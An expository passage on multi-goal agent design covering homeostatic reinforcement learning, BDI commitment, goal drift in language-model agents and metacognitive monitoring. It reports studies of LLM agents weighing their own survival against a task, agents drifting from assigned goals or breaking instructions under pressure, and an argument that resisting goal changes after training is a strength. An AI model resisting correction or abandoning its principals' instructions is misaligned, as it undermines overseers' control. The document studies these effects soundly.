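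A margin doesn't fix two other weaknesses in the example. First, delivery started out much stronger than charging, yet after its long first turn the two goals get equal time. To give delivery three-quarters of the time, the designer would have to make it fatigue a third as fast as charging and recover three times as fast. Second, the strengths don't depend on the battery's charge. If the robot starts at 60 percent and uses 10 points per step, it runs flat after the sixth step, just before fatigue would have sent it to the charger. Fatigue works better as a backstop to keep the robot from pursuing one goal endlessly, with routine decisions left to a method that uses the battery gauge.

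### Needs with set points

Fatigue makes the robot leave the charger after a while, whereas a homeostatic design makes it leave once it has enough charge. Each need has a set point, a reference value like the 80 percent in the battery loop, and the agent treats any value above or below it as an error.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combined this idea with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Normally a designer decides what counts as a reward. In their theory it follows from the agent's needs. They first define a drive, which measures how far the agent's internal state H is from its set points:

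D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current level of need i and hᵢ* is its set point. If m and n are both 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for an outcome K is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose the robot must keep its battery at 80 percent and keep 20 parcels waiting at the loading bay. The lorries have to wait if there are fewer, and the bay gets blocked if there are more. The battery is at 64 percent and the bay holds 8 parcels, so the deviations are 16 and 12. If one parcel counts as much as one point of charge, the drive is √(16² + 12²) = 20.

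Charging to 80 percent removes the battery deviation and lowers the drive to 12, for a reward of 8. Charging another 16 points, to 96 percent, would raise the drive back to 20, for a reward of −8. Charging earns a reward or a penalty depending on how much charge the robot already has, so the robot needs no separate rule for when to stop.

The reward also shrinks as the robot approaches the set point. The first 8 points of charge earn 5.6 and the next 8 earn 2.4, which encourages the robot to address whichever need is further from its target. An unmet need also reduces the reward for meeting the others. If the bay were already full, the 16 points of charge would earn 16 instead of 8. Keramati and Gutkin cite similar effects in animals, such as hunger inhibiting sexual behaviour. They choose n > m > 1 so that rewards shrink near the set point even when only one need is unmet. This makes the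 agent averse to risk, because a rare large deviation is worse than frequent small ones.

Suppose an agent's reward is the reduction in its drive, which measures how far it is from its set points. An agent that maximises its total reward then provably also minimises its total deviation from the set points, provided that it discounts the future. For example, one plan might take the drive from 20 to 10 and then to 0, while another lets it rise to 40 before bringing it down to 0. The rewards are 10 and 10 for the first plan and −20 and 40 for the second. Both add up to 20, so an agent that doesn't discount has no reason to avoid the dangerous detour. If rewards in the second step count for only 90 percent, the direct plan totals 19 and the detour 16.

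The theory also accounts for anticipation. In one experiment, animals received an ethanol injection every day after a distinctive cue. Ethanol lowers body temperature, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. When the cue came without ethanol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent also learned to warm up after the cue, because doing so in advance reduced its total deviation from normal temperature.

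An agent that learns by trial and error could let a need reach a fatal level before it learns to prevent this. Keramati and Gutkin tested this risk by starting 100,000 simulated agents 30 units away from the set point with no knowledge of which actions were good. Over 1,500 trials, none strayed further than 61 units. This is reassuring only if the fatal level lies beyond 61 units, and each action in the simulation moved the state by only one unit. A robot that can drain half its battery in one trip has much less opportunity to learn from small mistakes.

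The idea has since moved beyond small simulations and now works with deep neural networks, camera images and real robots, according to the review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025). The review also describes a version by Dulberg and colleagues in which each need has its own learner, and the learners compete to choose the next action. In complex environments, this version was more efficient than a single learner handling every need, which gives some support to Muraven's proposal to build goals as separate agents.

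### Language models with two needs

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether a language model can maintain its set points just by reading a description of them, without special machinery. It used two small models released in 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the simplest homeostatic task, a model chose how much of a resource to consume at each step to keep one variable near a target despite random fluctuations. Both models mostly succeeded.

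With two variables, each with a target of 100, the models often failed. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both near their targets for about 40 steps, then began consuming too much for one of them, which ended 227 above its target after 100 steps. In another run, it increased its consumption by 5 units almost every time, up to 325 in a single step, and finished 10,978 above the target. Throughout, it kept the other variable within a few points of its target.

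These failures occurred even though the task involved no hard trade-off. The two variables were independent, and when one was too high, the model only had to stop consuming and wait. One line of code that makes up any shortfall and otherwise does nothing would have controlled both variables much better.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose gave language models two quantities to accumulate without limit, but with diminishing returns, so balancing the two gave the best results. Claude 3.5 Haiku ended one run with 1,076 units of one quantity and 154 of the other. An explicit hint to keep the two balanced improved performance, but GPT-4o mini still finished one run with 125 units of one and 1,105 of the other.

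The models may have been imitating their own recent actions, so that a few large numbers in a row led to more large numbers. Or their training may have taught them to treat more as better by default. Pihlakas and Kuriakose proposed both explanations but did not test them. They also published selected runs instead of failure rates, and current models are far more capable. The results are therefore best read as a warning that a model can understand a set point and hold it for 40 steps without having a mechanism that will hold it for 100.

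Models also differ in how they weigh their own survival against a task. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulated world in which agents could reach a treasure only by crossing a lethal poison zone. Some models abandoned the task and others went ahead. GPT-4o made an average of 11 hesitant moves near the edge of the zone, and GPT-4.1 made about one. A company that replaced one model with the other could therefore unintentionally change how its agent balances these goals.

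One approach is to balance the goals outside the model. In *The Pro-Action Operator*, Gerpe surrounds a language model with six linked regulators that work like thermostats. The software adds a description of their state to the model's prompt, but no instructions on how to respond. This makes the reference values explicit, but the model can still ignore them.

### Can many goals make up for a bad one?

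Muraven argues that his design is safer because "there simply is not one goal to misspecify". If the designer gets one of many goals wrong, the others should limit the damage, though that depends largely on how the agent combines the goals.

Suppose a designer mistakenly rewards the robot for scanning parcels at the loading bay instead of loading them, so it can score by scanning the same parcel repeatedly. The designer also mistakenly gives this goal a weight of 30, while each of the others has a weight of 2. The table shows how many hours of an eight-hour shift the robot wastes on scanning.

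| How the robot combines its goals | One other goal | Five other goals |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up weight × hours | 8 | 8 |
| Adds up weight × log(hours) | 7.5 | 6 |
| Takes equal turns | 4 | 1.3 |

An agent that maximizes a plain sum spends every hour on the goal that adds the most per hour, so having more goals changes nothing. The logarithm gives each goal diminishing returns, so early hours on a neglected goal are worth a great deal, and each extra goal takes some time away from scanning. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that plain sums in training contributed to the lopsided behaviour they observed, and propose training with functions that have diminishing returns.

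Goal fatigue can produce equal turns, which fit Muraven's argument best. But the turns become equal only after the first one ends. If the second mistake gives scanning a starting strength of 30 instead of 0.8, the robot scans for 591 steps before it first switches to charging, even without a margin. If every scan adds more to the goal's strength than fatigue removes, the robot never switches. So fatigue can limit a bad goal only if the goal's strength has a maximum.

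Set points seem to offer this kind of protection, since they define how much is enough for each need, but only if the designer chooses them correctly. Suppose someone enters the loading bay's set point as 2,000 parcels instead of 20. With 20 parcels in the bay and the battery at 64 percent, loading 16 more parcels earns a reward of 16, while charging the missing 16 percentage points earns less than 0.07. The robot will still learn to charge, because a robot with a flat battery can't load anything, but it will charge only as much as loading requires. Keramati and Gutkin count it in favour of their theory that one need dampens another, but this dampening makes the designer's error worse.

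Sharing time among its goals only limits the harm an agent causes gradually. A robot that wastes an hour scanning does less damage than one that wastes eight, but if a bad goal leads it to drive across a walkway full of people, a single step is enough to cause harm. The other goals must also be sound, and they may all be wrong if they depend on the same faulty sensor.

Muraven weakens this protection by allowing some goals to be "sacrosanct" and override everything else. If such a goal were misspecified, nothing could balance it. He recognizes part of this danger, noting that an agent with an overtrained rule never to hurt a human might be unable to give an injection. He also lets an important goal postpone fatigue for a time, so a designer who sets a goal's importance too high weakens the mechanism that should limit it.

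In his earlier paper, Muraven goes further and says that the interplay of goals will correct a misspecified goal in the long run, but nothing in the design does this. Taking turns doesn't change the goals themselves, so after charging, the robot returns to scanning parcels it has already scanned. Someone would have to find the mistake and change the goal. Yet Muraven expects that changing or removing a goal after training would probably make the whole system fail catastrophically, and he presents this resistance to change as a strength.

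## When should an agent keep to a plan, and when should it drop it?

Some resistance to change is useful, because a robot that reconsiders its decisions every time something happens will get little done. But it needs to reconsider them sometimes, or it will carry on with plans that no longer serve a purpose, such as driving to a loading bay long after the lorry has left.

A rough calculation shows how these costs trade off. Suppose the robot needs half a minute to think its plan over, and something makes the plan worthless once every 100 minutes on average. If it reconsiders after every T minutes of driving, it spends 0.5/T minutes thinking for each minute it drives. When a plan fails, the robot drives on for about T/2 minutes before it finds out, which adds T/200. The total loss is

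0.5/T + T/200

The robot loses the least time when T is 10, about six seconds per minute of driving. It loses 30 seconds per minute if it reconsiders every minute, and more than ten if it reconsiders every 40 minutes. In general, the best interval is about √(2c/q), where c is the time one reconsideration takes and q is the number of failures per minute. If the warehouse changes four times as fast, the robot should reconsider twice as often.

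But a robot that reconsiders its plan only at fixed intervals can't do so sooner in response to what it senses. It has good reason to reconsider at once if there is smoke in the aisle, but usually not if a new parcel appears at the far end of the building.

### Plans as commitments

The philosopher Michael Bratman developed a theory of intention in the 1980s that addresses this problem. He argued that an intention has a role of its own, separate from beliefs and desires, because a person who intends something has settled a question and can stop weighing it. Most philosophers had treated an intention as some combination of the two. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned Bratman's theory into the outline of an artificial agent.

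Suppose the robot plans to get a parcel onto the ten o'clock lorry. The plan gives it a specific problem to solve, which is how to reach the lorry by ten. It also rules out incompatible options, such as charging until a quarter past ten. The robot can then build on the plan by arranging for its next trip to start from the loading bay, where it expects to be.

Such plans are usually partial. The robot can commit to the lorry at nine and choose an aisle later, since details it fixes too early often go to waste. It only has to fill in each detail in time to carry out the plan.

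In this design, a compatibility filter discards new options that conflict with existing plans. The filter must take much less computation than full deliberation, so it might compare only times and places. A second mechanism, the filter override, lists conditions under which the agent reconsiders a plan despite the conflict. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when a conflicting option triggers the override, and bold when it doesn't.

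They illustrate the possible results with Rosie, an imaginary repair robot that arrives with a new picture tube for a faulty computer screen.

| What Rosie finds | Does she reconsider? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast off | Yes | She turns it up and saves a tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Repair is slightly better, but deciding takes longer than it is worth |
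| The old tube is repairable but nearly worn out | Yes | She keeps her plan and has wasted time |
| A worse spare tube | No | She loses nothing |
| A slightly better spare, easy to compare | No | She misses a worthwhile improvement |
| A slightly better spare, hard to compare | No | She is right not to spend time on it |

No override can avoid all the bad results. If Rosie reconsiders more readily, she misses fewer improvements but wastes more time, and the reverse is also true. The designer can only choose a balance based on how bad each result would be. When tubes are expensive, for example, Rosie should reconsider whenever she might save one.

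### The belief-desire-intention architecture

Designs of this kind are called belief-desire-intention (BDI) architectures. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, which may be wrong. Desires are the states it wants to bring about, and they may conflict. Intentions are the courses of action it has chosen. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes a program that runs such an agent in a repeating cycle.

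Suppose the robot learns on its way to the lorry that pallets are blocking aisle 3. It updates its beliefs, then generates options: take aisle 5, wait for someone to clear aisle 3, or go and charge. It deliberates and selects aisle 5, which becomes an intention. It executes the next action, driving to the end of the aisle, and collects any new events. Finally, it drops any desires and intentions that have been fulfilled or become impossible, and the cycle starts again.

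A BDI agent's stored intentions are a compromise between two older approaches. Under classical decision theory, an agent would choose again after every change, while an ordinary computer program runs to the end whatever happens. A BDI agent keeps its last choice and reconsiders it only under certain conditions.

Rao and Georgeff admit that the idealised cycle is not practical, because it requires proofs that no computer is guaranteed to complete. Working systems instead use a library of ready-made plans, each with a triggering event and a condition for using it. One such system, OASIS, managed arriving aircraft with up to 70 or 80 agents running at once, and in 1995 it was on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. Its scheduling agent kept to a landing order until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. A change in the wind alone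 did not make it recalculate the order.

### What releases a commitment

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) defines three kinds of commitment by what ends them. Here, φ stands for the intended state, such as the parcel being on the lorry. "Optional ◇φ" means that φ eventually comes true in at least one possible future.

| Commitment | The agent keeps its intention until | Release condition |
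|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes φ | BEL(φ) |
| Single-minded | it believes φ, or stops believing φ is possible | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) |
| Open-minded | it believes φ, or stops having φ as a goal | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ) |

If the lorry leaves early, a blindly committed robot keeps trying to load the parcel, while a single-minded one gives up once it knows the lorry has gone. An open-minded robot also gives up, because in this logic an agent can only have goals it believes are achievable. If the customer cancels the order while the lorry is still waiting, only the open-minded robot can stop. Unlike goal fatigue, these conditions don't depend on how long the agent has held the intention.

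All three robots rely on their beliefs, so if a scanner wrongly registers the parcel as loaded, they will all drop the intention. Rao and Georgeff also assume that no intention lasts forever, and from this they prove that a blindly committed agent will always come to believe it has succeeded. If a forklift has crushed the parcel, the blindly committed robot can satisfy the axioms only by coming to believe something false. Rao and Georgeff prove actual success only for agents whose beliefs are true, including those about the future, and they concede that real agents will find this condition hard to meet.

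An agent can also mix strategies. Rao and Georgeff suggest one that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. A robot using it can abandon a delivery, but once it has chosen aisle 5, it doesn't look for a better route while aisle 5 remains open. This saves a lot of thinking but sometimes makes the drive longer. We can't use the logic to judge whether the trade-off is worthwhile, since it has no measure of the resources thinking uses.

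### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

Researchers have used simulations to measure how keeping or dropping a plan affects an agent's performance. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built the simulation described in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). In it, a robot moves around a grid and scores points by bringing tiles to holes, while objects appear and disappear at rates the experimenter sets.

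In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified version to compare bold agents, which finished each plan before reconsidering, with cautious ones, which reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly relative to the agent and planning took a long time, while cautious agents did better when the world changed fast and planning was quick. These results agree with the formula for the best interval, in which the interval shrinks as q rises and c falls.

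Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated the test in a richer Tileworld, where agents also had to refuel and could choose between better and worse ways of filling a hole. The experiment covered 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of 80,000 time steps for each combination. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before completing its plan, while the least committed stopped to weigh every change it perceived.

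The most committed agent scored higher at every rate, though not by much. Its advantage was largest at moderate rates and not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest. Pollack argues that an agent in a slow world has time to think anyway. As the pace rises, the time spent thinking matters more, but so does each missed opportunity, because the agent can complete only a few of the tasks on offer.

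The two studies seem to disagree about worlds that change quickly, where Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agents did best but Pollack's most committed agent never did worse than the less committed ones. The override in Pollack's agents may explain the difference. These agents filtered out options that conflicted with their plan unless the options were important enough to reopen it, so even a strongly committed agent could respond to a major change.

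### Working out when to reconsider

A fixed degree of commitment suits only the conditions its designer had in mind, so later researchers looked for ways to let the agent decide for itself when to reconsider its plans. On one definition, an optimal agent deliberates if and only if doing so would change its intentions. But Bratman and colleagues had already seen that if an agent could tell in advance that deliberation would favour a new option, it might as well adopt that option straight away.

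A real agent has to work with estimates. It should reconsider when

p × g > c

where p is the probability that thinking will change the plan, g is the time the change would save and c is the time the thinking takes. Suppose thinking takes half a minute. If news of a new parcel changes the robot's plan one time in ten and then saves four minutes, the expected gain is 0.4 minutes, so the robot should drive on. If a blocked aisle changes the plan six times in ten with the same saving, the expected gain is 2.4 minutes and the robot should stop to think. Some later work calculates such policies in advance, by treating the choice between thinking and acting as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decisions with uncertain outcomes.

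The agent could also learn its threshold for reconsidering. Bratman and colleagues suggest raising it after too much fruitless deliberation and lowering it after too many missed opportunities. This feedback loop adjusts the agent's degree of commitment, but missed opportunities are harder to detect than fruitless deliberation. The agent can count the times it deliberated and changed nothing, but it often won't find out about a better route that it never considered. Unless it occasionally looks for alternatives when doing so seems unnecessary, it would tend to become too bold.

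### Goal drift in language-model agents

An agent built on a language model often has no separate store of intentions. Its goal is an instruction in the system prompt, at the start of the context window (the text the model can read at one time). A record of everything the agent does builds up after this instruction. Goal drift is the agent's tendency to move away from the assigned goal as this record grows.

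In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured how far agents drift from an assigned goal in a simulated investment fund. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic traded shares, told either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. News reports and emails pushed them towards the other goal without ordering them to switch. The drift score is how much this pressure reduces the share of the budget invested in stocks that suit the assigned goal, so an agent that invests 80 percent correctly without pressure and 60 percent with it scores 0.2.

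Over 30 trading quarters, agents given a plain instruction to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Those given an emissions goal scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift nearly disappeared when the prompt called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other goal.

This emphatic wording was not enough in a second test. The agents first had to pursue profit as a means to reducing emissions, then return to the emissions goal once the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 of its runs, even after 64 quarters, but it sometimes failed to sell the polluting ones it already held. All four models had more trouble selling than buying.

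Newer models resist direct pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) ran the fund for 30 steps with 2025 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found almost no drift. It then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted for 30 steps. Over the next ten steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a simulated emergency room, where the agents only had to sort a queue of patients, most models recovered after a similar takeover, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

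Whether an agent keeps to an instruction also depends on what the instruction asks for. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 programming tasks in a row and ran each experiment ten times. One instruction required the agent to skip a security check to save time, while comments in the code argued for keeping the check. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the instruction in every run. When the instruction required the check and the comments argued for skipping it, GPT-5 mini did not drift. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke either instruction, although Grok drifted from a separate instruction to protect users' privacy.

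### Is an instruction a commitment?

These experiments use "goal drift" for two opposite failures. An agent that gives in to emails drops a commitment without being released from it. An agent that keeps its polluting shares after the fund has reached its target holds on to a commitment that should have ended. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines goal drift in the second way, as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. Its example is a checking agent that rejects answers even though they already meet its team's goal.

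In BDI terms, the prompt in the two-phase test states a release condition, but no procedure enforces it. The model has to detect that the fund has reached its target and then change its behavior. Arike and colleagues suspect that models tend to copy the pattern of their earlier actions. When they replaced the first phase with a single long message that repeated one token, there was little drift in most cases. When they replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. They treat this evidence as only suggestive. An agent that copies nonsense also scores badly because it can't trade, whether or not its goal has changed.

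Menon and colleagues provide more direct evidence. After 15 steps of pursuing profit, they rewrote the system prompt as if it had asked for low emissions from the start. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, even though the context window no longer contained an instruction to do so, only the record of their earlier actions. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering usually switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

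An instruction therefore partly functions as an intention. It gives the model a problem to solve, and in the newer models it filters out most conflicting options. But the text remains after its purpose has ended, and its influence can fade even when the text is unchanged. Fan and Lan (2026) make a similar distinction in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, their review of older architectures and current agents. They rate a stored record of an intention below a working control mechanism, because nothing acts on the record automatically. They found systems that implement parts of BDI control, but none that combines persistent intentions with reconsideration and the authority to change the agent's method during a run.

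The scaffold, the software around the model, could supply the missing procedure. It could store the goal with its release condition, check the condition after every step and rewrite the prompt when the condition is met. Menon and colleagues' experiment shows that rewriting the prompt won't always be enough. For some models, the scaffold would probably also have to remove or summarise the record of the model's work on the old goal, so that the model has less earlier behaviour to copy.

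## How does an agent notice a fault, and when is monitoring worth its cost?

A release condition only covers an ending that someone foresaw, such as the lorry leaving or the customer cancelling. Many faults are unforeseen. *The metacognitive loop I* (Anderson, Oates and colleagues, 2006) describes a robot in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles, that ran into a fence its sensors could not detect. It registered no obstacle, so it kept trying to drive forward until someone shut it down to save its motors. The robot could have noticed this fault without knowing anything about fences, by predicting that driving forward would change its position and then checking whether it did.

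### Expectations and anomalies

A prediction stored to detect faults is called an expectation, and a violated expectation is called an anomaly. Schmill, Oates and colleagues give three examples of expectations in *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems*: an internal state will take a new value, a sensor reading will rise at a certain rate, or an action will reach its goal before a deadline. When the warehouse robot docks, it can expect its status to change to "charging", its gauge to rise by one percentage point a minute and its charge to reach 80 percent within 15 minutes. It can also predict averages, such as the number of parcels it delivers per hour, to detect problems too small to notice in a single delivery. A language model's estimate of its own confidence can also serve as a prediction if it is accurate.

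Having several expectations about one action can help an agent locate a fault. *Ontologies for Reasoning about Failures in AI Systems* (Schmill, Josyula and colleagues, 2007) describes an agent that moves one square along a grid to collect a reward. The agent expects its horizontal position to change by one, its vertical position to stay the same and the reward to arrive. If only the reward is missing, the movement worked, so the agent should suspect either the sensor that registers rewards or its own information about where the reward is.

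An agent's beliefs can also contain anomalies, such as contradictions. In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so a robot that believed aisle 3 was both open and blocked could infer anything. Anderson and colleagues use active logic, in which each inference takes one time step and only the inferences the agent has already made count. The agent can then notice when it holds two contradictory beliefs and stop reasoning from either until it has settled which is right.

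Sometimes an agent has no prediction to compare with what happened. *Toward an Integrated Metacognitive Architecture* (Cox, Oates and Perlis, 2011) describes Meta-AQUA, a program that explains events in stories. It also learns from an impasse, where it tries to generate an expectation and fails, and from a surprise, where it never tried to predict anything.

Since outcomes rarely match predictions exactly, the agent needs a threshold to decide which deviations count. Suppose a trip normally uses 10 points of charge on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and a rougher floor raises the average to 14. If the figures follow a normal distribution, the choice of threshold has these effects:

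| Alarm if a trip uses more than | False alarms per 1,000 normal trips | Average trips needed to notice the rough floor |
|---|---|---|
| 13 points | 67 | 1.4 |
| 14 points | 23 | 2 |
| 16 points | 1.4 | 6.3 |

The robot can also wait for three consecutive trips above 14 points before raising an alarm. This produces fewer than one false alarm per 80,000 trips, but the robot takes 14 trips on average to notice the rough floor.

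### Watching oneself or the world

Anderson and colleagues argue that an agent should mainly watch itself, because watching the world takes far more work. The world is large and keeps changing, and nobody can know in advance which parts of it will matter. The agent is much smaller, and its designer knows which measures of performance count. By watching those measures, the agent will detect the effect of any change in the world that alters them, and Anderson and colleagues see no reason to use resources to notice other changes. A robot that tracks its delivery times needs no list of everything that could slow it down, such as pallets, wet floors and worn tyres.

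The robot still has to look at the world, but it can use an anomaly to decide where to look. When deliveries on one route slow down, it can inspect the aisles on that route instead of surveying the whole building all the time.

An agent that monitors only its own performance can't detect a change until it has started to do harm. Conant and Ashby make the same objection to pure error correction. A robot that watches only its delivery times has to skid on a wet floor before it notices a problem, whereas one that looks out for wet floors can slow down first. Self-monitoring is therefore most useful for faults that are hard to foresee and do little damage the first few times, while an agent is better off watching the world directly for known dangers.

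### The metacognitive loop

In *Logic, self-awareness and self-improvement*, Anderson and Perlis (2005) propose a three-step cycle they call the metacognitive loop. The agent notes an anomaly, assesses it, and guides a response into place. It then keeps monitoring and tries another response if the first doesn't work.

An early version of the loop ran inside a program that let people direct simulated trains in ordinary English. Suppose a user asks the program to send the Boston train to New York, and it picks one of several trains in Boston. The user says no and repeats the request. The original program would send the same train again. With the loop, the program notes the contradiction, assesses it as a possible wrong choice of train, and sends a different one. If Boston has no other train, it asks for the train's name.

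The loop rests on the hypothesis that a few general responses are enough for most faults. Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues, in *The Metacognitive Loop*, list trying again, asking for help, checking the equipment, making small random changes, ignoring the problem and giving up, among others. An agent can therefore benefit from noticing a fault even if it can't explain it. They give the example of a NASA satellite that turned as instructed, which pointed its antenna away from Earth and left it unable to receive the command to turn back. If it had expected regular messages and made small random movements when none came, it might have regained contact.

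Anderson and colleagues took the idea for the loop partly from psychology. People with frontal lobe damage struggle when a word they have learned to use for big things starts to mean small ones, which suggests that the brain has specialised parts for noticing and handling such changes. The loop can help a machine even if the brain doesn't work this way. Later versions are modules that designers can attach to an existing system, and the cognitive architecture MIDCA builds on the loop.

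### A learner whose rewards change

The 2006 paper tested the loop on Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. The learner keeps a table with a number, the Q-value, for every action in every state. This number estimates the total reward the learner can collect if it takes that action and then acts as well as it can, with later rewards counting for less. After each action, it updates the table:

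Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a))

Here s is the current state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the next state. max Q(s′, b) is the value of the best action available in s′. The learning rate α (0.5 in the experiments) determines how far one experience moves the old value. The discount factor γ (0.9) makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a step earns no reward but leads to a square whose best action is worth 10. If the step's Q-value starts at 0, it rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5 after the first visit and 6.75 after the second, then approaches 9 with further visits. The learner usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but with probability ε, here 5 percent, it acts at random so that it keeps finding out what other actions do.

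A Q-learner is already a feedback loop, since the bracketed term in the formula compares an outcome with a prediction. The experiments tested whether a further check on its performance would help.

The learner moved around an 8 by 8 grid with a reward or penalty in each of two opposite corners. After reaching either one, it restarted from a random square. The rewards stayed the same for 10,000 steps, then changed abruptly, and the learner continued for another 10,000. Anderson and colleagues tried 22 kinds of change, with 20 runs of each. They measured performance as the learner's average reward per step divided by that of a perfect learner.

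They estimated the size of each change as

T/16 + 3V⁺ + V⁻

where T is the number of squares from which the best direction changes, V⁺ the number of penalties that become rewards and V⁻ the number of rewards that become penalties. If a reward of 10 and a penalty of 10 trade places, all 64 squares need a new direction, so the size is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. If rewards of 19 and 21 trade places, the best directions stay the same and the size is 0. A penalty that becomes a reward counts most because the learner avoids that corner and seldom discovers the improvement.

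The ordinary Q-learner did worse after larger changes, with a correlation of −0.85 between the size of the change and later performance. This correlation is partly built in, because the formula for the size of a change gives extra weight to changes that are hard for Q-learners. But it still shows that continual learning alone handles some changes worse than others.

Anderson and colleagues then added a very simple monitor. If the expected reward failed to arrive three times in a row, the learner discarded its policy, meaning everything it had learned about which action to take where, and started again. The monitored learner's advantage over the ordinary one grew with the size of the change (correlation 0.79). When the rewards of 10 and −10 swapped places, the ordinary learner's table still favoured the wrong corner, so it had to unlearn the old values, while the monitored learner could start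 from an empty table.

When 19 and 21 swapped places, the monitor did harm. The old policy was still right, but the unexpected rewards made the learner discard it, and the learner earned much less until it had relearned the policy.

### Tuning the monitor

The simple monitor was also slow to detect some large changes. After a reward became a penalty, the learner visited that corner at most twice, except by chance, so the third surprise could take a long time. A more sensitive version also registered a surprise when the learner took three times as long as expected to find a reward, or when its average reward fell to 85 percent of the expected level. This version reacted faster to large changes but overreacted to minor fluctuations. In some runs, it went through three or four policies after a single change in the rewards.

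A refined version scored each surprise for seriousness. After three surprises, it discarded the policy only if the scores added up to more than 7. Otherwise, it raised ε by a tenth of the total and let it fall back over 2,000 steps. If a reward of 21 becomes 19, each surprise scores 1, so three of them raise ε from 0.05 to 0.35. If a reward of 10 becomes a penalty, that surprise scores 4, and two long waits for a reward add 2 each, for a total of 8, so the learner discards its policy and starts again. After either response, it waited 2,000 steps before responding again, to give the change time to work.

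The table shows average performance after the change, over all runs. It includes two versions that always responded by raising ε to 0.8.

| Response to three surprises | Performance |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary Q-learner) | 0.530 |
| Discard the policy | 0.545 |
| Discard the policy, sensitive detection | 0.546 |
| Explore more for 2,000 steps | 0.510 |
| Explore more, fading over 2,000 steps | 0.526 |
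| Choose by seriousness (refined version) | 0.567 |

The refined version did best, but it beat the ordinary learner by only about 7 percent. The ranking also depends on how long the experiment lasts. The version that explored more for 2,000 steps had the worst average, because most of those steps were random. But over the last 2,000 steps of each run, it scored 0.70 and the ordinary learner 0.60, so it might have come out ahead in a longer test.

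According to the 2006 paper, the refined version did at least as well as the ordinary learner after every kind of change. But Haidarian and colleagues, several of whom worked on both papers, later wrote that it did somewhat worse after medium-sized changes.

The experiments show that checking performance is useful, but they provide little evidence that metacognition is. Cox and colleagues concede that this version was not strictly metacognitive, because it monitored behaviour directly instead of reasoning about beliefs. Schmill and colleagues add in *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems* that a programmer could easily have anticipated all of its responses and written them into the learner.

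On the other hand, a grid may understate the value of monitoring, because a Q-learner that keeps exploring will eventually recover without help. Many real systems can't explore at random because a random action could be disastrous, and some can't keep learning because their knowledge would drift. If such a system doesn't notice a fault, its performance will suffer indefinitely.

### When monitoring pays

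Anderson and colleagues derive a simple condition for when monitoring raises performance. Let D be the number of true detections over some period, and V the average value of each, meaning the performance that the response saves compared with letting the agent recover by itself. Let F be the number of false alarms, and I the average performance that each needless response loses. If the agent's performance without a monitor is P, its performance with one is

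P − F × I + D × V

so monitoring helps if D × V > F × I. Missed faults don't appear in the formula, because an agent without a monitor would miss them too.

Suppose a monitor makes 4 true detections that each gain the agent 60, for a total of 240. If each false alarm loses it 10, then compared with having no monitor, the agent is 40 better off with 20 false alarms, breaks even with 24, and is 60 worse off with 30.

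Rearranging the condition gives the share of alarms that must be true:

D / (D + F) > I / (I + V)

With these figures, a monitor is worth having only if more than one in seven of its alarms is true. Most of its alarms can therefore be false, provided that a needless response does much less harm than an unnoticed fault.

The condition also helps set the threshold. If the robot has 4 faults like the rough floor in 1,000 trips, a threshold of 14 points causes about 23 false alarms, and the gain is only about 12. A threshold of 16 causes one or two false alarms but takes about four more trips to notice each fault. Even if each trip of delay reduces the value of a detection by 5, so that it is worth about 38 instead of 60, the gain rises to about 140.

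A milder response to each alarm lowers I, which is one reason the refined Q-learner beat the sensitive one overall, but it can also lower V. After some of the largest changes, the refined version underestimated the problem and explored a little more when it should have started over.

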